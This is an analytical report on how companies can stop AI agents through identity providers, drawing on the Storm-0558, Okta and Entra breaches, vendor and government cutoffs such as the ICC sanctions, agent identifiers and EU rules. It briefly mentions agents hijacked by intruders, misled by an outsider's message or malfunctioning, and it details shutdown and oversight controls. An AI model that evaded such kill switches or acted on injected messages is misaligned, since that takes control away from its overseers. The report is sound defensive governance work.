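An identity provider may seem to work normally during a break-in. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that the Cyber Safety Review Board linked to China forged tokens that Microsoft's email service accepted. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire in March 2021. A separate flaw let the group use tokens signed with that key to open business and government mailboxes too.

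The board found that the group had reached mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's, and had kept access to some for at least six weeks. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. That department paid for detailed logs, and its staff had written their own rule to flag unusual access to mail. They discovered the intrusion on 15 June. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. When the board reported, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

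A kill switch is little use against forged tokens. A resource server that checks only the signature and the expiry time will accept them, even if an administrator has disabled the account they name. Short lifetimes don't help either, because whoever holds the signing key can sign another token. The provider has to withdraw the key, which causes a brief outage because every genuine token signed with it also stops working.

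Microsoft has since moved its token-signing keys into hardware security modules, devices that sign with a key without letting anyone copy it. It also replaces the keys automatically, which removes the manual process that caused the 2021 outage. Customers on cheaper subscriptions now get more of the detailed logs that the State Department had paid for.

### Okta's support system

Okta's breach later that year was in its customer support system and did not reach the service that issues tokens. According to Okta, an intruder had access to the support system from 28 September to 17 October 2023 and opened files belonging to 134 customers. Some were browser recordings that customers had uploaded so that Okta could diagnose a problem, and they contained session tokens. The intruder used those tokens to take over sessions at five customers. In late November, Okta added that the intruder had also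 downloaded the names and email addresses of nearly everyone who used the support system.

The intruder got in through a service account. Okta said the most likely explanation was that an employee had saved the service account's password in a personal Google account, and that an attacker had broken into that Google account or one of the employee's devices. The password manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta on 29 September, and the security firm BeyondTrust did so on 2 October. Okta disabled the service account more than two weeks after the first report.

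In response, Okta stopped employees from using personal Google profiles in Chrome on its laptops. It also gave customers the option to tie an administrator's session to a network, so that a stolen session token doesn't work from another one. That option would have limited the attack on the five customers, but it doesn't protect an ordinary agent's token, which would need a separate safeguard.

### A flaw that reached every Entra tenant

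In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra that he said "could have allowed me to compromise every Entra ID tenant in the world", The Stack reported. Microsoft's own services used powerful internal tokens to act for users, and an old interface failed to check which customer a token belonged to. An attacker could therefore have impersonated any user, including the administrators with the highest privileges.

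The tokens bypassed Conditional Access, lasted 24 hours, could not be revoked and were not logged when issued, according to a September alert from Abu Dhabi's financial centre (ADGM, 2025). Mollema explains in *One Token to rule them all* that an attacker could also have created new identities, granted them any permission, and then moved into Microsoft 365 and Azure.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft deployed a fix worldwide within three days. On 6 August it also blocked applications from requesting such tokens for the old interface. Microsoft said it had found no sign of abuse, but the missing logs limit customers' ability to confirm this. It is less clear how long the flaw had existed.

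The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and classes it as affecting only a hosted service. Customers had no patch to install, so they could not have protected themselves by acting quickly. Fixing the flaw also doesn't undo what an intruder has already done. If anyone had created an extra agent in Acme's tenant that July, the agent would still have been there in August, with its own valid credentials.

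Outsiders found all three problems: a government customer in the first case, Okta's customers in the second, and an independent researcher in the third. Three cases are a small sample, and providers presumably catch many intrusions that never become widely known. But Acme shouldn't plan on its provider being the first to notice.

### What agents add to the damage

Even before agents, an intruder who took over an administrator's account could read mail and reset passwords. With agents, the same account may also control a vault of tokens for other companies' applications, or a blueprint whose credential works for 250 agents. These credentials often don't belong to a person who might notice a strange sign-in on their phone.

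Misuse also gets faster. Suppose an intruder takes control of 200 agents that can each act every two seconds, for a total of 100 actions a second. If Acme needs 35 minutes to notice and decide, as in the refunds example, the agents could complete 210,000 actions in that time.

Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how the group Storm-0940 used an agentic AI system to speed up an attack through ConnectWise, whose software IT providers use to manage customers' systems. The attack let the group abuse applications' credentials across Microsoft 365 environments. A company's own agents use this type of credential when they act without a user.

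An intruder could also use the switch to halt Acme's support desk, or to disable a monitoring agent before stealing something. An administrator could halt the desk by mistake. If Acme's Conditional Access rule blocks all agents except approved ones and someone deletes the exceptions, every agent fails at its next token renewal. With five-minute tokens, Acme would have almost no time to notice the error before its agents stopped.

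Turning accounts back on can be slower than turning them off. Microsoft warns that if an administrator disables a user account and immediately enables it again, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the account, and Exchange takes 35 to 40. Agents' user accounts may well behave the same way, and Acme can check this with one test agent.

### Safeguards for the provider and its administrators

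Hardware-protected signing keys are the right response to the 2023 theft, and a customer can reasonably ask any provider whether it uses them. But they only prevent an intruder from copying the key. An intruder who controls the signing service can still use the hardware to sign a token. They also would not have helped against the 2025 flaw, because nobody had to steal a key to exploit it.

Emergency accounts are administrator accounts that a company keeps for when normal access fails. Microsoft recommends at least two, protected by strong authentication and exempt from rules that might lock everyone out. Such an account would let Acme repair a mistaken Conditional Access rule. If it holds its role permanently, it would also work when Privileged Identity Management fails. It won't help when Entra can't authenticate anyone, because it signs in to Entra too. An exempt account with permanent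 power is also an attractive target for intruders. Acme should protect each account with a physical security key kept in a safe, and have every sign-in alert several people.

Two-person approval protects against intruders and careless administrators, but requiring it for every change would delay cutting off a rogue agent. One person should be able to stop one agent, while a second should have to approve any change that stops more than, say, ten agents or gives agents new permissions. Acme also has to make sure a second person is available. If each of four authorised people answers within ten minutes 90% of the time, both members of a fixed pair will answer in that time 81% of the time, but at least two of the four will do so 99.6% of the time. These figures assume that each person's availability is independent of the others', which won't be true if they all sleep at the same time because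 they share a time zone.

Approval by two people doesn't catch a change that both think is harmless, so routine mass changes should also go out in stages. Front Door's history supports staging but also shows how it can fail. On 9 October 2025, engineers doing a manual cleanup bypassed the Microsoft protection system that had blocked a bad configuration. On 29 October, another bad configuration passed every stage because it caused a crash only after the health checks, and it overwrote the saved copy meant for recovery. Tiwari and colleagues report that Microsoft has since made such faults show up within ten seconds at each stage and lengthened the rollout of changes from between five and ten minutes to about 45. A 45-minute rollout would suit Acme's new rules for agents but not an emergency stop, which needs a faster route and a tested way to reverse it.

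Independent logs could help Acme notice a break-in that its provider has missed. Acme should copy the identity provider's logs and each application's logs to storage that its identity administrators can't alter, then compare them. Every token that an application accepts should match a record of the provider issuing it, so a token without one may be forged. The comparison works only if applications log an identifier for each token, and many applications may not. A simpler check is to ask the sponsor of every agent created in the past month whether they have heard of that agent.

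The last safeguard is a way to revoke access at the application without the identity provider. Acme could keep a local administrator account in the chat service and another in the ticket tool, and use them to delete an agent's grants and keys. During an outage, this is the only reliable way to stop an agent that holds a day-long token. During a break-in, Acme could also use these accounts to make the applications stop trusting the provider. That would block forged tokens but also lock out employees, so it suits a payroll system under attack better than a chat service with one suspicious login.

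These accounts are the kind of access Acme's inventory is meant to eliminate. Acme should keep as few as possible, list each in the inventory, and guard them as strictly as the emergency accounts. It should then run the shutdown drill a third time and count how many of the test agent's jobs its staff can still stop without using the identity provider.

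## Who should hold the power to cut agents off

Local administrator accounts in its applications let Acme stop an agent even when its identity vendor can't or won't. But the companies that run those applications can also stop the agent without Acme's agreement, and a government can order them to. How much this should worry Acme depends on what each party can see and whom it answers to.

| Who | How it can stop the agent | What it can see | Whom it answers to |
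|---|---|---|---|
| Acme's administrator | Disable the agent's identity, or delete its grants and keys | Sign-in records, the agent's purpose and sponsor, any application logs Acme collects | Acme's management |
| Identity vendor | Refuse the agent tokens, or suspend Acme's whole account | Token requests, but usually not what the agent does with the tokens | Acme under its contract, shareholders, governments where it operates |
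| Application vendor | Revoke tokens or block requests | Every request the agent makes to that application | Acme, shareholders, governments, and other customers whom a faulty agent might disrupt |
| Agent's maker | Suspend the agent or its access to a model | Instructions and tool calls, if they pass through its servers | Whoever holds the account, which may be an employee and not Acme |
| Government | Order any of these companies to act, or forbid them to serve Acme | Whatever the law lets it demand | Courts and, in a democracy, voters |

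A vendor can cut off a customer without seeing much of what the customer was doing. In 2025, Microsoft reviewed whether Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's ban on using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft (2025) said it had not looked at the ministry's content and had relied on its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails. It then switched off some services for a unit of the ministry. An identity vendor that reviewed Acme's agent in the same way might know how often the agent requested tokens without reading any tickets.

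Application vendors see more, but they may have a commercial reason to refuse an agent. A ticketing company that sells its own agent would benefit if Acme's stopped working. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, use an economic model to compare three ways of settling who decides whether an agent may use a customer's account:

- **The application vendor decides.** It can protect its systems and its other customers. It can also wait until Acme has built its work around the agent and then demand more money. Acme and the agent's maker expect this, so they invest less from the start.
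- **The user decides.** The vendor loses that bargaining power. But the agent's maker doesn't pay for all the harm that a faulty agent does to other people, so it spends too little on safety.
- **Certification decides.** The vendor has to admit any agent that meets set requirements, such as explicit authorization, a way to revoke it, an audit trail and limits on its request rate. It may refuse the rest.

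Certification does best in Zhang and Xu's simulations, but they chose the parameters for illustration and don't claim to estimate any real dispute. Certification also needs a certifier that both sides trust, and a certificate issued last month is little evidence about an agent that an outsider's message has since misled. Application vendors therefore need the right to suspend even a certified agent immediately, perhaps with a duty to justify the decision afterwards. Salesforce could not have revoked the Drift tokens for every customer at once if it had needed to argue the case with each of them first.

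### How concentrated the market is

Microsoft and Okta are among the leading sellers of identity services to companies, but public evidence about their market shares is weak. In 2025, the research firm Gartner named both companies leaders in access management for the ninth year in a row, but that ranking compares products and doesn't count customers. The public outline of a market share report by IDC, another research firm, lists Microsoft, IBM, Okta and CyberArk as the companies that shaped the year in Asia-Pacific, excluding Japan and China, but gives no percentages.

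Better figures exist for cloud computing, where many agents run. In July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority put Amazon's and Microsoft's shares of British spending on cloud infrastructure at 30% to 40% each. Those shares don't measure control over the agents' identities, since an agent on Amazon's cloud can get its tokens from Entra or Okta.

Acme's reliance on a single vendor matters more to it than how concentrated the market is. If 80 of its 100 agents get their tokens from one vendor, that vendor can stop all 80, whatever its share of the world market. Acme can calculate each vendor's share of its agents from its inventory, and should weight each agent by how much harm losing it would do.

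### Microsoft's bundle

Microsoft can fit three of the table's vendor rows at once, because it sells agents, the cloud they run on, the applications they use and the identity service that grants them access. In 2026, it also tied its main controls on agents to a particular licence.

On 17 June, Microsoft announced in *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026) that it would add both features to two subscriptions, Agent 365 and the broader Microsoft 365 E7, between early July and early August. Customers already using the features without either subscription would need a licence to continue. Microsoft's documentation had been warning that a requirement was "starting soon". By August, *Licensing Conditional Access* stated that Conditional Access for agents requires an Agent 365 licence.

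The change affects emergencies as well as everyday rules, because an administrator would use Conditional Access to block every agent in a tenant. Microsoft said existing policies would not change, which leaves open whether it will keep enforcing them for a customer who doesn't buy the licence. Acme should get a written answer before it relies on those policies.

In May, Microsoft (2026) argued for buying everything together because most organisations collect identity signals in one system, enforce policies in another and manage their response in a third, which slows decisions and leaves openings for attackers. The fast revocations that ERNW measured at SharePoint and Teams give this some support, since Microsoft runs both the identity provider and those applications. But part of the advantage comes from Microsoft's decision to keep its revocation mechanism closed to outside vendors.

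Competitors argue that companies don't run all their agents in one place. Okta (2026) calls its product a "neutral platform" that covers agents from several builders without locking the customer into one ecosystem. Descope says agents from elsewhere can register with Amazon's AgentCore, but complains that they need Amazon credentials and that every identity operation goes through Amazon's interfaces. Both companies sell the alternative they recommend. Descope concedes that outsiders can't copy everything Amazon does. Amazon's platform verifies an agent's identity when the agent starts, without any stored secret, and controls the agent's access to Amazon's own services from end to end.

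Competition authorities have challenged Microsoft's bundling in neighbouring markets. The European Commission objected that Microsoft gave Teams an unfair advantage by including it with Office. In September 2025, the Commission made binding Microsoft's commitments to sell its Office suites without Teams at a lower price and to let rival products work with its software. Britain's competition authority found in its cloud decision that Microsoft's software licensing made it harder for Amazon and Google to compete. Neither decision dealt with agents' identities.

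The Teams commitments suggest two tests for agent controls. The first is whether customers can buy the controls without the whole suite. Microsoft roughly passes, because it sells Agent 365 separately from E7, though Acme would still need a standard licence alongside it. The second is whether rivals get the same technical access as Microsoft's own products, and they don't get it for revoking tokens early.

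### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. Under the order, anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support" risked fines and prison. Khan then lost access to his Microsoft email account, though the court and Microsoft have given different accounts of how this happened.

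Court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). Microsoft had not responded to a request for comment when the article was published in May.

Later that month, Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection" of the official, and had never ceased or suspended its services to the court. Both claims could be true if Microsoft cut off the official but kept serving the court, or if the court disabled the account itself. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated in June that the company had not stopped its services, according to heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

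In 2026, Microsoft director Hugh Milward went further, telling a committee of British MPs that the decision to end Khan's email was the court's and "not Microsoft's". This was probably at the 10 February hearing, for which the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026) lists him as a witness. Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy and asked the committee to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The company returned to its earlier wording about a "process" but still maintained that the court decides which users have access.

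The public evidence doesn't establish who disabled the account. That may matter less to other customers than it seems to, because the sanctions gave both parties a strong reason to disable it. The maximum penalty for violating them is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. A government can get an account disabled without access to an identity provider's controls if it can frighten the people who have that access. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* describes European fears that Trump could use American technology companies as a "kill switch".

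An agent working on Khan's behalf would probably have lost access to his mail when he did. Cutting off a whole organisation is worse, because all its agents become unable to renew their tokens, and so do the administrators who would have to deal with queued messages and half-finished jobs.

#### What the court and European bodies did next

On 31 October 2025, the International Criminal Court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government set up. This replaced only part of the court's American software. The prosecutor's office also stores and analyses evidence with products from American companies, including Relativity, which has a five-year contract worth $2.5 million. In September 2026, the Russian trade outlet CNews reported that the court had decided to stop using every system belonging to a company under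 American jurisdiction (*Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США*, 2026).

Choosing a European supplier didn't remove the risk. Ten days later, CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026) reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch cloud and secure email provider, had dropped its contracts with the court. American sanctions can also reach foreign companies that help a target, so a Dutch supplier may decide that one customer isn't worth the risk. Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026) reports that Microsoft had also stopped working with the court, but its only source is a defence lawyer quoted by the Russian state agency TASS.

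On 9 October 2026, the United States sanctioned the court itself. Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’*, reported that American companies have six months, until about 9 April 2027, to end their business with it. Eight governments, including those of Germany, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, objected in a joint statement.

The EU's strongest legal response would be its blocking statute, a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies from complying with foreign sanctions the EU has listed. The Dutch foreign minister has called it the "nuclear option". The chairs of five European Parliament bodies urged the Commission to use it (The Brussels Times, *European Parliament condemns US sanctions on International Criminal Court*, 2026). The Coalition for the International Criminal Court did the same in its *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026), warning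 that banks, insurers and technology companies in Europe were at risk. Reboul argued in *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026) that the Commission should act before the American wind-down period ends. But on 9 November, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the statute a last resort, and the Commission had set no date (EconoTimes, *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating*, 2026).

The statute would legally require a company like ProcoliX to ignore the sanctions. It would not protect the company from American penalties, and it could not compel a parent company in the United States to continue a service. The court therefore needs systems it can run without the consent of anyone under American jurisdiction, and it has until April 2027 to finish building them.

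### Four ways to arrange control

Most companies will never face sanctions, but every company has to decide how many vendors can stop its agents. Suppose Acme runs 60 agents on Microsoft's cloud, 30 on Amazon's and 10 on its own servers, and the agents use 12 applications in total.

| Arrangement | Speed of shutdown | Coverage | Exposure to one vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One identity provider for everything | One action, then minutes if tokens are short-lived | Every agent and application connected to that provider | Highest, since one vendor can stop all agents and employees |
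| A separate agent provider above the employee one | One action, and almost immediate at a gateway | Registered agents on any supported cloud | High, since either vendor can stop an agent that works for an employee |
| One provider per cloud, linked by shared standards | One action per cloud unless the signals between them work | Strong inside each cloud, weak between clouds | Moderate, since one vendor's failure leaves the other clouds running |
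| Control left with each application | One action per application, often effective at once | Every application, including those where agents use API keys | Lowest, unless one vendor supplies most of the applications |

A single identity provider is the simplest to use in an emergency. The administrator knows where to cut off access, and one set of logs shows all 100 agents' token requests. But one order, outage or break-in also affects all 100, along with the employees who might do the agents' work by hand.

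Okta has offered the second arrangement since May 2026. A company can leave its employees in Entra or Ping and manage its agents in Okta, which says an administrator can revoke an agent's access with a single action. An agent that works for an employee may then depend on both vendors, one for her sign-in and the other for its own access. If each service is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both are available 99.8% of the time:

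*0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.998*

The agent's expected downtime doubles, from about 9 hours a year to about 18, but Acme gets two places to stop such an agent. The extra layer doesn't protect against a government that both companies answer to. Microsoft and Okta are both American, so using both would not have helped the court.

With one provider per cloud, a failure at Microsoft stops Acme's 60 agents there and leaves 40 running. Stopping all 100 takes three actions, and an agent on one cloud may hold tokens for applications on another. Shared standards are supposed to let one vendor's revocation take effect in another's applications. The OpenID Foundation's *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025) says today's standards work well inside one organisation's systems but will struggle as agents work across several, and warns that proprietary products could fragment the field before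 better standards arrive. Few applications have yet shown they can receive another vendor's revocation signals, so Acme should assume it will need all three actions.

Leaving control with each application makes it slow for Acme to stop everything. At five minutes per application, one administrator would need an hour to cut off access to 12, though four administrators could do it in 15 minutes. Applications can also cut off access that the identity provider never handled, such as the developer's API key in the ticket tool. But in a case like the refunds attack, no vendor sees the whole pattern, so none has a reason to object.

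For an ordinary company, the best choice is probably one identity provider for daily use, with independent control at the two or three applications where an agent could do the most damage. The second arrangement is worthwhile if a company already has many agents on several clouds. An organisation that a foreign government might target should give more weight to the fourth arrangement and run its most important applications itself.

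Whichever arrangement it chooses, Acme should make stopping an agent easier than restarting one, because a ticket agent restored by mistake may go on leaking messages, while a mistaken block by the chat vendor delays some fault reports. Acme can let several parties stop the agent but let only its own staff decide whether to restart it. Its contracts should also require each vendor to give notice and reasons, where the law allows, before suspending the whole account, and to hand over a copy of the agents' records.

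### Identifiers that no single company controls

All four arrangements identify an agent only to the companies that Acme deals with. If the agent spams anyone else, the recipients can't tell whose it is or whom to ask to stop it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, where an instance is roughly equivalent to one chat session. The identifier would be linked to information such as the system's documentation, past incidents, and any agents that created the instance or that it created.

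In one of their scenarios, an agent that makes recommendations across many websites begins to malfunction. Several websites report it to the deployer, the company that runs the agent for its user. Because the agent presents the same identifier everywhere, the deployer can see that the complaints are about one instance, investigate, and shut it down. Access tokens don't allow this. A website that revokes its own token stops the agent there, but the agent can go on to a new site, and nothing links its activity on the two sites. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) makes the same point about OAuth tokens, and adds that these tokens can't connect the actions of sub-agents to the agent that created them.

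The scheme depends on deployers answering messages, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some won't. In the version they suggest, the deployer also issues the identifiers, so a company still controls them. They leave agents that people run on their own hardware to future work, and suggest Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues security certificates to websites, as a model.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) removes the issuing company by using decentralised identifiers. The agent's software generates a pair of cryptographic keys and derives an identifier from them, so the identifier is unique without a central registry. The agent proves that the identifier belongs to it by signing a message that anyone can check. A fingerprint of the AI model wouldn't distinguish one agent from another, because every agent running the same release has the same fingerprint.

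This design makes accountability harder because no company issues the identifier, so none can withdraw it. A website can block an identifier, but the agent's owner can generate another in a fraction of a second. Blocking works only if websites refuse agents they don't know, or if each identifier leads back to a person or company who would suffer from a bad record. That link to a person creates the danger to privacy.

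Chan and colleagues describe several ways that identifying agents could harm their users. Records of what an agent did and when could reveal its user even without a name. Websites could use a long-lived identifier to track users, as they do with cookies, and advertisers or political campaigns could try to influence a particular person's agent. Hackers could steal the deployer's list of which user runs which agent, and an overreaching government could demand it. Someone could also copy an identifier and use it to commit a crime, putting an innocent user under suspicion.

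They recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people, and they would still let agents without identifiers use services. That seems a sensible balance. A bank has good reason to ask who is behind an agent that wants to transfer $50,000, but a website that lists train times doesn't.

### What public bodies ask for

By the spring of 2026, the US standards institute NIST had asked questions about agent identity but had set no rules. Its February concept paper, by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, describes a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. In the same month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on standards for agents. Otsuka and colleagues, who surveyed the field in April, found that the concept paper had five areas of focus but no guidance on implementation. They also found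 no US federal law on AI identity. A company that cites NIST's work on agents can therefore show that it is following the subject, but cannot claim to comply with any NIST rules for agent identity.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Companies that use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, and must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Acme's ticket agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants would.

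An identity provider's kill switch may not satisfy Article 14 by itself. A recruitment agent that loses access halfway through a batch could leave 40 applicants rejected and 60 unread. Reaching a safe state would require a way to finish or undo the batch. Otsuka and colleagues also point out that the Act classifies systems by risk but doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds what its user delegated.

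These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, so a company should confirm which date applies to its system. The Act's transparency rules, such as the requirement to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, have a separate timetable.

The EU also supervises some technology suppliers to financial companies. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025, lets the European financial authorities designate technology suppliers as critical. In November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Okta. The authorities can demand information from a critical supplier, inspect it and recommend changes, and can fine it for refusing to cooperate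 with an inspection. As a last resort, a national supervisor can order a bank to stop using the supplier.

The same law requires banks to have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports an important function, whether or not the authorities have designated it critical. For an identity provider, the plan would have to cover agents as well as employees: a copy of the register, a second way to authenticate each agent, and a list of the applications that would need to be set up to trust a new provider. A bank that has tested such a plan is better prepared for an outage or a licence dispute, but it may still have very little time if a government orders the supplier to stop serving it, because the law does not oblige a supplier to keep serving a customer under foreign sanctions.
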